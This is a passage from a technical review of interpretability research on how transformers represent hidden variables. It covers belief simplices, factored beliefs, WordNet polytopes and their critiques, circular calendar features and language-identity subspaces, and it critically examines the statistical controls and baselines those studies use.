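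Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out that such a network can instead start from the belief before any tokens, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and add a separate correction for each token. Each correction is the change in belief that the token would cause if it were the only one observed. The correction shrinks as the token gets further back, because the hidden state may have changed since. In the version of Mess3 above, it is multiplied by 0.55 at each step.

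For short sequences the sum comes close to the correct belief, but a run of identical tokens pushes it too far:

| Tokens seen | Belief from Bayes' rule | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| A, B | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| A, A, A | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.83, 0.09, 0.09 |
| A many times | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 |

The sums also form a fractal, but its shape differs from that of the fractal of correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues found the fractal of sums in the activations just after attention. The vectors that the attention head added pointed to the corners of a triangle, one for each token, and their weights decreased with distance at about the predicted rate. The next part of the layer, a small network that works on each position separately, then transformed this fractal into the correct one.

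They found both shapes with principal component analysis, which does not use the true beliefs, so the shapes did not depend on a fitted map. In the model trained on the process in the table, the first two components accounted for 89 percent of the variance after attention, so the triangle was the main structure there.

The theory also predicted when a model would need more than one attention head. If the process always leaves its current state, an A makes state 1 less likely one step later and more likely two steps later. The corrections then have to alternate in sign, which one head cannot produce because its attention weights are non-negative. In this case, models with one head failed to learn the correct geometry, while models with two heads learned it by using the second head to add vectors in the opposite direction. However, the theory gives the wrong sign for the token vectors at the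 first two positions, and it becomes less accurate when tokens reveal much more or much less about the state.

### Several hidden variables at once

A text has many attributes, such as language, tone and topic. Four languages and three tones make twelve combinations, and a belief over these needs eleven dimensions. Separate beliefs about language and tone need only 3 + 2 = 5. They lose no information if language and tone are conditionally independent, meaning that once the tokens are known, learning the tone would not change the belief about the language.

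In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several hidden processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five processes side by side, three of them copies of Mess3, and merged their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. The token labels did not show that each token had five parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, and five separate beliefs would vary in 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95 percent of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Most of the models had activations of only 120 numbers, too few for the joint belief, but models with 480 numbers gave similar results.

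Shai and colleagues tested whether the five beliefs had separate subspaces by varying one process at a time and measuring which dimensions the activations moved in. The dimension counts for the five processes added up to 14, but the five subspaces together covered only 12 dimensions. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were exactly orthogonal, so the subspaces overlap slightly.

The five parts of each token are themselves categorical variables, three with three values and two with four. Together, they took up about 12 dimensions in the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any layer has acted. This matches K−1 dimensions for each variable with K values, or 3 × 2 + 2 × 3. If every value had its own orthogonal direction, the token vectors would span 13 dimensions, so an approximate count of 12 doesn't rule that out.

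The models also represented beliefs separately when doing so made predictions worse. In one experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and a genuine token gives information about all five processes, so the beliefs become correlated. The models' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten with 20 percent noise, and slowly gained dimensions with more noise. Language and persona are probably correlated in real text too, so a model might represent them separately and lose some information about how they are related.

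When a model represents its beliefs about two independent variables separately, a linear probe for their combination can give inaccurate probabilities even if both beliefs are accurate. For example, the probability that a text is both Dutch and formal is the product of two probabilities, and no linear map can calculate a product exactly from its two factors.

### Two agents that respond to each other

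In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this work to processes that influence each other. They used two agents, each a small hidden Markov model whose behaviour depends on the other's last output. They proved that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent as long as the observer sees everything the agents exchange. By training step 50,000, linear probes recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992.

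That number should be compared with a baseline, because when they swapped the agents' roles, the same kind of probe reached at least 0.83 on an untrained network. The sequences have only eight tokens, and even random weights preserve much of the information in them. Training still reduced the probes' error by a factor of 40 to 280, and probes for shuffled beliefs explained almost nothing.

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these beliefs. They replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence and compared the output with the correct prediction for the altered pair. In the main setup, the edit closed about 98 percent of the gap between the original output and the correct prediction.

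The edit worked only when it was derived from a map that predicts activations from beliefs. Reversing the probe, which predicts beliefs from activations, was unreliable because probes sometimes use directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. This supports the warning by Yao and colleagues against using probe weights for steering. In two setups with a different type of agent, the edits worked less well, and in one case the output ended up further from the target than with no edit. The cause of these weaker results is not yet known.

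Separate beliefs are not enough when the observer sees only one side of the exchange. In another pair of agents, hiding one agent's tokens raised the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 percent of the variance in the exact beliefs from 8 to about 22. In the trained models, the number rose from 16 to about 27 on average, even though hiding the tokens gave the models less information.

### A variable planted in ordinary text

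All the models so far learned from meaningless symbols. Jerpelea instead had the model Gemma-2-2B write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its word choice. For each value, Jerpelea added a different direction from a sparse autoencoder to Gemma's activations. The eight directions were nearly orthogonal and did not occur together in natural text, so their meanings gave the values no obvious order. In contrast, the weekdays that others have found arranged in circles already have an order in ordinary language.

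The order of the values came only from how the variable changed. At each token, the variable kept its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring values on a ring, so it stayed at one value for about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a new model with 110 million parameters, the student, on the text alone.

Jerpelea could still calculate the exact belief state. The calculation is the same as for Mess3, except that the writing model supplies each token's probability under each of the eight directions. An ideal observer making this calculation has access to the writing model and the rules of the ring, which the student lacks. It still picks the correct value for only 76.2 percent of tokens, because most words reveal little about the variable.

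Two control students had the same design. One learned from text without the hidden variable. The other learned from text with the same eight directions and the same average stay, but its variable could jump to any of the other seven values. Jerpelea tested all three on text from the ring:

| Student | R² for the belief state | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 52% |
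| Trained without the variable | low | above chance |

Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The student without the variable did better than guessing because the eight directions also occur in natural text. The student trained on random jumps did nearly as well as the main student because about 20 tokens from one value are often enough to identify it.

Jerpelea attributes the 0.08 gap in R² to knowledge of the ring, which narrows down the next value after a switch. The two students performed equally well before the first switch in each document, where there is no earlier value to use. This fits the explanation, but the evidence that the student learned the ring's rules rests on a small difference.

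### The false ring

Jerpelea then looked at how the eight values were arranged. In layers 9 to 11 of the main student, the centroids plotted on the first two principal components appeared in the exact order of the ring. But averaging alone can produce this picture, because tokens just after a switch still carry traces of the previous value.

A small amount of mixing is enough to produce a ring. Suppose the eight true centroids are all equally far apart, so they have no order, but each measured centroid takes a fifth of its weight from its two neighbours. The first two principal components then show a perfect ring and explain 41 percent of the variance.

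To remove this effect, Jerpelea recalculated the centroids from tokens before the first switch in each document. The ring no longer appeared in the first two components, but the plane in which the centroids best follow the ring still explained 38 percent of their variance at layer 11. Jerpelea repeated the fit for all 2,520 ways of ordering eight values on a ring. The true order ranked first, whereas it ranked near the middle for both control students.

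The ranking is strong evidence that the order of the ring left a trace in the student, but the trace is modest, and most of the centroids' arrangement has nothing to do with the ring. Eight centroids vary in at most seven dimensions and the fitted plane uses two, so the plane explains an average of 2/7, or 29 percent, of their variation across all orderings. With the true order, it explains about nine percentage points more.

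The belief state could also account for the remaining ring. Before the first switch, the student's input does not rule out that a switch has already happened. A student that has learned the rules should therefore give the neighbours of the current value more probability than values further away. If activations represent beliefs as mixtures of eight corner points, averaging the activations again pulls each centroid towards its neighbours, even if the corners are equally far apart. One could test this by fitting the activations as mixtures of eight corners, weighted by the ideal observer's beliefs, and checking whether the corners lie on a ring. Without this test, the experiment shows that the variable's rules affect the centroids, but not whether they affect the geometry of the values or only the beliefs about them. Jerpelea did not intervene on the student, so it is also unknown whether the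 ring affects its predictions.

### Tracked distributions in a pretrained model

These experiments are the cleanest tests of belief geometry because the researchers know the hidden variable. They can calculate the exact belief states, shuffle them as a control, or change one property of the data and train again. But the models are tiny by current standards, and the hidden variables have few values and follow simple rules. Researchers looking for belief simplices in a larger pretrained model, such as Gemma-2-9B, have no exact belief states to compare their results with.

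In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, lists of whole numbers drawn from a known normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the true distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve. Varying the spread produced a second curve.

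A multiclass probe identified which of nine means a prompt had, with 87 percent accuracy in the first layer and 99 percent in the last. One-vs-rest probes worked less well, as expected for values that lie close together along a curve. A probe that separated means of 300 and 350 also separated pairs of means near those values but not pairs farther away, so no single direction represented the mean over its whole range.

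Sarfati and colleagues steered the model by moving activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the predicted spread had become much too large by the time the predicted mean reached 500. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value. They conclude that the straight line leaves the set of states the model normally uses. However, we would also expect a large spread if the model split its probability between means of 300 and 700. An equal mixture of the two distributions has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224, compared with 100 for each distribution alone.

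The model itself went through such a phase when the numbers in a prompt switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700. Its predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues compared this with an ideal observer that assumes the distribution never changes. After 1,000 numbers around 300 and 100 around 700, that observer would predict a mean of about 336. The model adapted much faster, but this does not show that it departs from Bayes' rule, because an ideal observer that allows for switches would also adapt quickly.

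When Sarfati and colleagues added the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread, the result missed the true centroid for that combination. This does not contradict the experiments with separate subspaces, because the probability of each number depends on the mean and spread together, so the condition for separate beliefs fails. The mean is also continuous and ordered, and Sarfati and colleagues do not expect unordered categories such as cats, dogs and horses to form the same kind of smooth curve. A language or a persona is closer to those categories than to a mean.

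## Word categories in trained models: polytopes, circles and the test against chance

Researchers can't calculate a pretrained model's ideal belief states, but they know that a robin is a bird and that Tuesday follows Monday, so words are a convenient place to look for simplices and circles. But almost any few points in a space with thousands of dimensions form a simplex, so a picture of one may not be evidence about the model.

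### From features to polytopes

Park and colleagues measure angles in a way that puts independently varying concepts at right angles. They call this a causal inner product, and they estimate it by whitening the output vectors γ(y):

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Adding the vector v for "is an animal" to an activation must make animal words more likely without changing the odds of one animal against another. Adding v changes the log-odds between two words by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), which must be zero for "cat" and "dog", so a perfect animal vector has the same dot product with g(y) for every animal word y. If v has length one, that dot product is a positive number b, and Park and colleagues rescale v to length b. Features can then be added and subtracted, so the step from mammal to bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector.

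A category such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} becomes a polytope made up of the vectors for its values and all their weighted averages. Park and colleagues prove that this polytope is a simplex if the model can produce every probability distribution over the values. If three of the vectors lay on a line, for example, moving along it could not make the third value more likely without changing the odds between the other two. The proof shows that the polytope for K values has K−1 dimensions, but it does not determine the lengths of the edges.

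Their main theorem concerns hierarchies. Adding the animal vector must not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so the animal vector is perpendicular to the vector from mammal to bird. It is also perpendicular to the bird vector minus the animal vector, which distinguishes birds from other animals. If the animal vector has length 3 and this difference has length 4, the bird vector has length 5, by Pythagoras' theorem. The polytope for kinds of animal is therefore perpendicular to the vector from plant to animal.

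### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested these predictions with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept every category with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of the model Gemma-2B, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They found each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words have nearly the same value and lie far from the rest of the vocabulary. This requires the covariance matrix of the category's words, which is hard to estimate from a few hundred words in 2,048 dimensions, so they used the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, a standard method for stabilising such estimates.

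Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70 percent of a category's words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for all others. Held-out words scored close to 1 for most categories, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0. The cosine between a parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to zero, as predicted. Llama-3-8B gave similar results. Without whitening, the parent and child-minus-parent vectors were no longer at right angles.

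They also calculated the effect of adding the step from plant to animal to an activation. The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06. The second change varied between word pairs with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds of one particular reptile against one particular mammal typically changed by a factor of about three, in either direction. The calculation involved no text, because at the output layer the change is a dot product that is the same in every context.

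### Nonsense categories

A post titled *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* challenged these results by running the same code on other word lists. One set contained six emotions, with words for each supplied by ChatGPT. Another contained five nonsense categories, each made up of about a hundred unrelated words. One of these categories began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories formed a simplex that looked like the one for animals. The directions for joy and sadness were at right angles, although one might expect them to be opposite. The critics later replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones, and the animal categories still formed polytopes.

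They explain the right angles as the default for vectors in a high-dimensional space. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B. Whitening brings word vectors closer to right angles because it removes the correlations between coordinates. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors orthogonal, and the theorem about hierarchies would then hold for any hierarchy.

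Take six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors have length one and are at right angles. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and divide the bleggs into "lants" (a), "nants" (b) and "blips" (c). If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, then:

blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), nant = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 3 × 1/9 = 0

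blegg·(lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

(blegg − rube)·(lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

All the predicted right angles appear, although the categories are invented. The right angles depend on using averages, which follow from Park and colleagues' rule for lengths. With sums instead, the first result would be 1 − 3 = −2.

Subtracting the mean leaves the six token vectors spanning only five dimensions, so whitening turns them into a regular simplex instead of six orthogonal arrows. The three results are still zero, because that only requires the vectors to have equal lengths and equal pairwise dot products. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can meet this condition only roughly.

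The critics attribute the polytopes to the high dimension of the space, where a random point almost never falls inside the convex hull of a few others. The number of points needed to make a random point likely to fall inside their hull grows exponentially with the dimension. Five category vectors will therefore be the corners of a simplex unless something forces one of them between the others.

In the plots, the words also cluster near the corners, even for nonsense categories, because the category vectors are fitted to those same words. Suppose we represent 100 words by random whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions and use their average as the category vector. Each word makes up a hundredth of that average. Because the other 99 largely cancel out, this is enough to give the word a score of about 1, while words outside the list score about 0. The standard deviation is √(100/2048), or about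 0.22, in both groups, so they hardly overlap even though the 100 words have nothing in common.

### Which objections the published controls answer

Held-out words provide the best evidence that real categories differ from nonsense ones. In the calculation above, a new word from the same nonsense category would score 0, because it was not included in the average. Park and colleagues found this pattern with shuffled vectors but not with real categories. The words in a real category therefore share a component that is also present in words not used for fitting.

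Their controls for the right angles are harder to interpret. In one, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from zero. They take this as evidence that the right angles aren't just an effect of high dimension. But if the random parent also replaced the true parent in the subtraction, we would expect a cosine far from zero even if all the vectors were orthogonal, and that would explain the result. For two orthogonal vectors u and v of equal length, the cosine between u − v and v is −0.71. The control does show that orthogonality between unrelated vectors isn't enough for the theorem, because the child vector has to contain the parent vector.

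Overlapping word lists can also produce right angles, because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. Park and colleagues found that the right angles survived when they shuffled the vectors, and their appendix explains that overlap alone can produce them, as it does for bleggs and lants. They then fitted each category's vector to a separate random 70 percent of its words, so that the child's list was no longer contained in the parent's. The real vectors stayed close to a right angle, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2. Random vectors should give roughly this value. If the child has half as many words as the parent, the same kind of calculation as before gives −0.24.

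This control rules out random word lists as an explanation, but it's weaker evidence for the theorem. Real categories pass partly because their words share a component, so it matters little which 70 percent one picks. If the subcategories together make up the whole category, the parent's average is also the average of its children, weighted by size. The child-minus-parent vectors then cancel out, and their weighted average dot product with the parent is exactly zero in any space. Only the spread of individual children around zero could support the theorem. (The vectors in the experiment aren't plain averages, so this holds only approximately for them.)

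Similarity between siblings is more informative. In Gemma, the vectors for categories with the same parent, such as mammals and birds, have clearly positive cosines, which fall to near zero after shuffling. Lants and nants both contain the blegg vector, but their cosine is also zero because their remaining parts point away from each other. An invented hierarchy can therefore satisfy the whole theorem without any similarity between siblings.

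The objection about joy and sadness is weaker than it looks, because two emotions share whatever distinguishes emotions from other words, and this makes their vectors more similar. Even when the vectors are measured from the emotions' own centre, any two of six emotions at the corners of a regular simplex have a cosine of only −1/5. The word lists also overlap, since "displeasure" and "disdain" appear under both anger and disgust. The example still shows that we can't tell from a right angle in these plots whether two categories are opposites or unrelated.

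None of the controls covers the polytopes themselves. Park and colleagues plot them using vectors fitted to the same words that appear in the plots, and show no shuffled version for comparison. The held-out results support a separate vector for each value, but the evidence that these vectors form a simplex is no stronger for birds and fish than for the toaster list.

### What a simplex claim has to show

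Random groups of words are also about equally far apart, so equal distances alone are not evidence of real categories. The averages of any two random groups of 100 whitened words are about √(2 × 2048/100), or 6.4, apart. The distances between real categories have to be larger than that, and they should stay the same when one calculates the averages from a different half of the words. Distances that differ from pair to pair in a way that a theory predicted are even better evidence. Zhao and colleagues found evidence of this kind in their small transformers. Early in training, the similarities between labels in some models had a correlation close to 1 with the pattern that shared attributes predict.

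After "The vet examined the", a model might give some probability to mammals and some to birds. Its activation should then lie between those two corners of the simplex, at a position that reflects the probabilities. At the output layer, that position can't directly be a probability, because steps in activation space add to log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of bird over mammal are −5 at the mammal corner and +5 at the bird corner. A quarter of the way from the first to the second, they are −2.5, which gives birds a probability of 8 percent, not 25 percent. A polytope of word vectors is therefore a geometry of concepts, not a belief simplex like the one in the Mess3 experiments.

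The result also has to beat a baseline fitted the same way. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that fitted maps identified a concept's parent with 74 to 84 percent accuracy in four models, and with less than 2 percent accuracy when the parents were shuffled. But only the test labels were shuffled, and every concept was given a wrong parent, so a map that was right 84 percent of the time could match at most 16 percent of the shuffled labels. Refitting the maps on shuffled training labels would be a harder test.

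Shuffled labels can also be too weak a baseline, because *k*-means, which divides points into compact groups, will find such groups in any cloud of points. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) examines claims that groups found this way in language models are hundreds of times better separated than shuffled ones. Random Gaussian clouds with the same covariance as the real word vectors came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the same separation. This baseline is strict, because real categories help determine the covariance that the random clouds copy. Untrained models had about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones, so training makes a measurable difference even though the pictures look alike.

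### Circular weekdays and months

Ordered categories allow a further test against chance, because their order can be right or wrong. If rotations and reflections count as the same, seven days can go round a circle in 360 orders and twelve months in nearly 20 million.

Engels and colleagues found their circles with a method that had no information about calendar order. They grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components of the rebuilt activations. In GPT-2, one group contained the days, another the months and a third the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. People chose which components to plot, which makes a chance ordering somewhat more likely, but the twelve months are still very unlikely to fall in order by chance.

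Engels and colleagues wanted to exclude two-dimensional shapes that are only combinations of simpler features. They call a feature separable if some rotation splits it into two independent parts, like latitude and longitude. A circle is not separable, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values. They call a feature a mixture if its parts never occur together, as with "breed of dog". To measure separability, they looked for the rotation that leaves the least information shared between the two coordinates. To detect mixtures, they looked for the line that passes close to the largest share of the points. In the weekday group, the coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information, and the best line passed close to 47.5 percent of the points. Among 1,000 groups, the three with circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score combining the two measures.

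To find out whether models use the circles, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, so finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

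In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues then changed the model's representation of the day. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. It usually worked better than replacing all five components, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because the five-component version left the rest of the activation unchanged, and that could still encode the original day.

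The experiment shows that a two-dimensional plane is enough to control the answer. The days could still form a simplex, because a linear map can send the seven corners of a simplex to points on a circle in any order. Starting from five components limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. The order in the unlabelled plots is better evidence against a simplex. A regular simplex varies equally in all its dimensions, so principal component analysis would not favour the plane that shows the days in calendar order.

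Intervening on the sparse autoencoder's plane, which Engels and colleagues found without fitting a circle, also worked. In Mistral's layer 8, it lowered the correct answer's score relative to the new target's by 2.0, compared with 2.6 for the fitted plane. When they used each plane in layer 6 instead, the autoencoder's plane had an effect of 2.3, while the fitted plane had almost none.

The days form seven clusters with nothing between them. To test whether the space between the clusters is meaningful, Engels and colleagues used phrases such as "very late on Monday". In Mistral, "very late on Monday" moved from Monday's position towards Tuesday's, and "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday's. This fits either a circle that represents continuous time or a simplex in which "very late on Monday" is a mixture of the Monday and Tuesday corners, since both would look the same in this plane.

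### How word statistics produce the shapes

Circles can arise in models that perform no calculation with dates at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of these vectors are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries of roughly

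M(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j)) ).

An entry in the matrix is positive if words i and j occur together more often than by chance. For months, Karkada and colleagues found that the entry depends mainly on how far apart the two months are. For example, January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. Each row of the matrix is then a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves completes one cycle a year and puts the months on a circle. Faster waves add ripples that bend the circle out of its plane.

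They calculated the size of these waves for associations that fade exponentially with distance. If the year runs from −1 to 1 and σ measures how slowly the associations fade, the size of the nth pair is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²). When the associations fade slowly, the second pair is about half as large as the first. The predicted curves closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations in a large language model.

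The months still formed a circle at moderate numbers of dimensions when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that also affects many other words. A word that is common in winter texts will be associated with both December and January, which keeps those months close even if they never share a sentence.

The same mathematics covers unordered categories. If each of the four seasons has an entry of 1 with itself, s with each of its two neighbours and t with the opposite season, the word vectors have three dimensions once the mean is subtracted. Two of them form the circle, and each has an eigenvalue (the squared size along that dimension) of 1 − t. The third separates spring and autumn from summer and winter, and has an eigenvalue of 1 − 2s + t.

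| Neighbour (s) | Opposite (t) | Circle dimensions | Third dimension | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 each | 0.8 | Regular tetrahedron |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 each | 0.4 | Flattened tetrahedron |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 each | 0 | Square on a circle |

If all pairs are equally associated, the four words form a regular simplex. As neighbours become more strongly associated, the simplex flattens into a circle. On this account, simplices and circles are two ends of one scale, and most real categories should fall between them. The theory describes vectors for single words, so it may not apply to a variable such as persona, which need not correspond to any particular word.

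Real circles seem to extend beyond two dimensions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the Mistral data from Engels and colleagues in three dimensions and found that the loops of days and months also rise and fall in the third. They suggest that bending is useful because it lets the next layer read more functions of a value linearly. For example, if the row of points at −1, 0 and 1 bends into a parabola, with x² as a second coordinate, a threshold on that coordinate can pick out the middle point.

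Modell and colleagues also propose a general rule, in which the values of a feature and their representations correspond one to one, without jumps. A circular feature must therefore appear as a loop and a timeline as a curve. They checked this for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and the order of the years along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order. A feature with m separate values only has to appear as m separate points, so the rule doesn't constrain how the values of an unordered category are arranged.

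### Unordered categories beyond the polytope

A category can also be modeled as a region instead of a corner. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) objects that Park and colleagues define categories only by listing their members, not by what the members have in common. In Xiong's model, each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold, and "bird" is the region where all the attributes of birds are above their thresholds.

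Xiong tested this on WordNet concepts from five domains, with attributes that GPT-4o had assigned. The test used F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of true attributes found. Fitted directions scored 78 to 83 percent for animals, plants and food, and 70 to 75 percent for events and cognition. Random directions scored 45 to 50 percent. Predicting which concepts are subtypes of others was harder. For animals in Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score was 77 percent, compared with 67 percent for a simpler method based on averages and 47 percent for a random one.

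The lattice in the title orders concepts by the attributes they share. Any table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, so the finding about language models is that this one agrees with WordNet. Xiong's regions also aren't necessarily mutually exclusive, since a point can satisfy the thresholds for both "bird" and "fish" unless some of their attributes conflict. Xiong doesn't measure the distances between categories, but if attributes largely determine where a concept lies, categories that share many attributes should be close together, which would make any simplex uneven.

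A comparison between models supports the view that distances between words are uneven. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* compares the pattern of similarities among about 300 words across 23 models from six families. The patterns agreed more between models than in 200 random permutations, and the agreement collapsed when the words' context was scrambled. High dimension alone can't explain this, because two unrelated sets of random vectors would not agree. A regular simplex can't explain it either, because its corners are all equally similar and the models would have no pattern to share.

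## Language identity

Language is the best-studied categorical variable in real models because good labels are easy to get. The FLORES-200 collection, for instance, contains the same sentences in 200 languages, and software can usually identify the language of a paragraph.

"The language" can mean the language of the input, the output or a single token. If a user asks a model to translate "the hand is warm" into Dutch, the input is in English and the output should be in Dutch. The language of a single token is less clear, because "hand", "is" and "warm" are also Dutch words. In ordinary text all three are usually the same, so a vector calculated from such text could represent any of them.

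### Eight languages in the output vectors

Marinov and colleagues measured the language of single tokens in four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch, Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese). For each of the 28 language pairs, they collected translated words that are one token long in both languages and averaged the differences between their output vectors. Differences for word pairs left out of the average still tended to point in its direction, though less clearly for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Lists of unrelated words would not show this agreement, so the directions do reflect language.

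The 28 directions are not independent, because eight centroids differ in at most seven dimensions. If the centroids c₁, c₂ and so on are corners of a regular simplex with edges of length √2, then:

(c₁ − c₂)·(c₃ − c₄) = 0

(c₁ − c₂)·(c₁ − c₃) = 1, which is a cosine of 1/2

Marinov and colleagues found that most pairs of directions without a language in common were nearly orthogonal. But random word vectors would give the same result, and the researchers concede that whitening can produce it. They rely instead on the exceptions as evidence, because these follow known relationships between languages. For example, in a simplex where related languages are close together, the step from German to Spanish overlaps with the step from Dutch to Portuguese, since both lead from the Germanic languages to the Romance ones.

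The tetrahedron for the four Germanic languages is informative mainly for its unequal edges, which may partly reflect spelling. For example, Spanish and Portuguese both write "casa" for "house", and if that word is a single token, its one output vector counts towards both languages. The German directions also overlapped with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises its nouns.

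### Reading the language of the input

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained multiclass linear probes to identify the language of English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese sentences from the last token, at 268 layers across six models. Before the first layer, accuracy was about 20 percent, which is chance for five languages. After the first layer, it averaged between 93 and 100 percent, depending on the model. Kim and Lee suggest that the first layer reorganises the representation space. A simpler explanation is that the last token is often a full stop, which reveals little about the language until attention brings in information from the rest of the sentence.

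In their introduction, Kim and Lee report an average accuracy of 99.8 percent for linear probes, but their detailed results show averages of 85.5 to 96.2 percent across layers. In five of the six models, non-linear probes were no more accurate than linear ones. In the sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, they were 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall and 8.5 points more accurate on Chinese, so linear probes may miss some of the language information in that model.

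In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) plotted activations for the same questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean on two principal components. In the plots for Llama 3 8B, the languages formed separate clusters in the early layers, moved together in the middle layers and separated again near the output. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it.

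The middle layers may still separate languages that appear merged in the first two principal components. Those components capture the most variance, which in these layers may come from the content of the questions. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) instead measures the distance from each sentence to each language's centroid. Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences with the same content formed three clear clusters, even in layers that earlier work had described as language-agnostic.

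Tezuka and Inoue also counted the dimensions that hold 95 percent of the variation within each language, and found fewer in early and late layers than in the middle. This count measures how sentences in one language spread out, not how the languages are arranged. Their formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so a cluster far from the origin would look low-dimensional even if it spread out in many directions.

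Tezuka and Inoue attribute the movement between clusters to what they call transfer neurons. Each neuron in a layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. They ranked neurons by how much this vector moves an activation towards a chosen centroid. In layers 1 to 20, the target was a midpoint between English and the other language. In later layers, it was the centroid of the other language.

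Switching off the top 1,000 neurons in the early layers, about 0.2 percent of all neurons, made the model worse at questions it had answered well. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score fell from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch and from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian, but only from 0.66 to 0.51 in Japanese and from 0.64 to 0.58 in Korean. Switching off random neurons had little effect. This pattern is odd for a transfer mechanism, because the languages closest to English should need it least. The neurons may also have other functions that are needed to answer the questions.

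### What a flat subspace leaves out

The centroids of eleven languages differ in at most ten dimensions. If changing the language only moved an activation from one centroid to another, those ten dimensions would contain the whole change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models, using mathematics problems in eleven languages. They calculated this ten-dimensional subspace from competition problems and measured how much of the difference between two translations of the same problem lay inside it. On a separate set of school problems, the share fell to 24–45 percent in the middle layers. Ten principal components calculated without language labels captured slightly more in two of the models.

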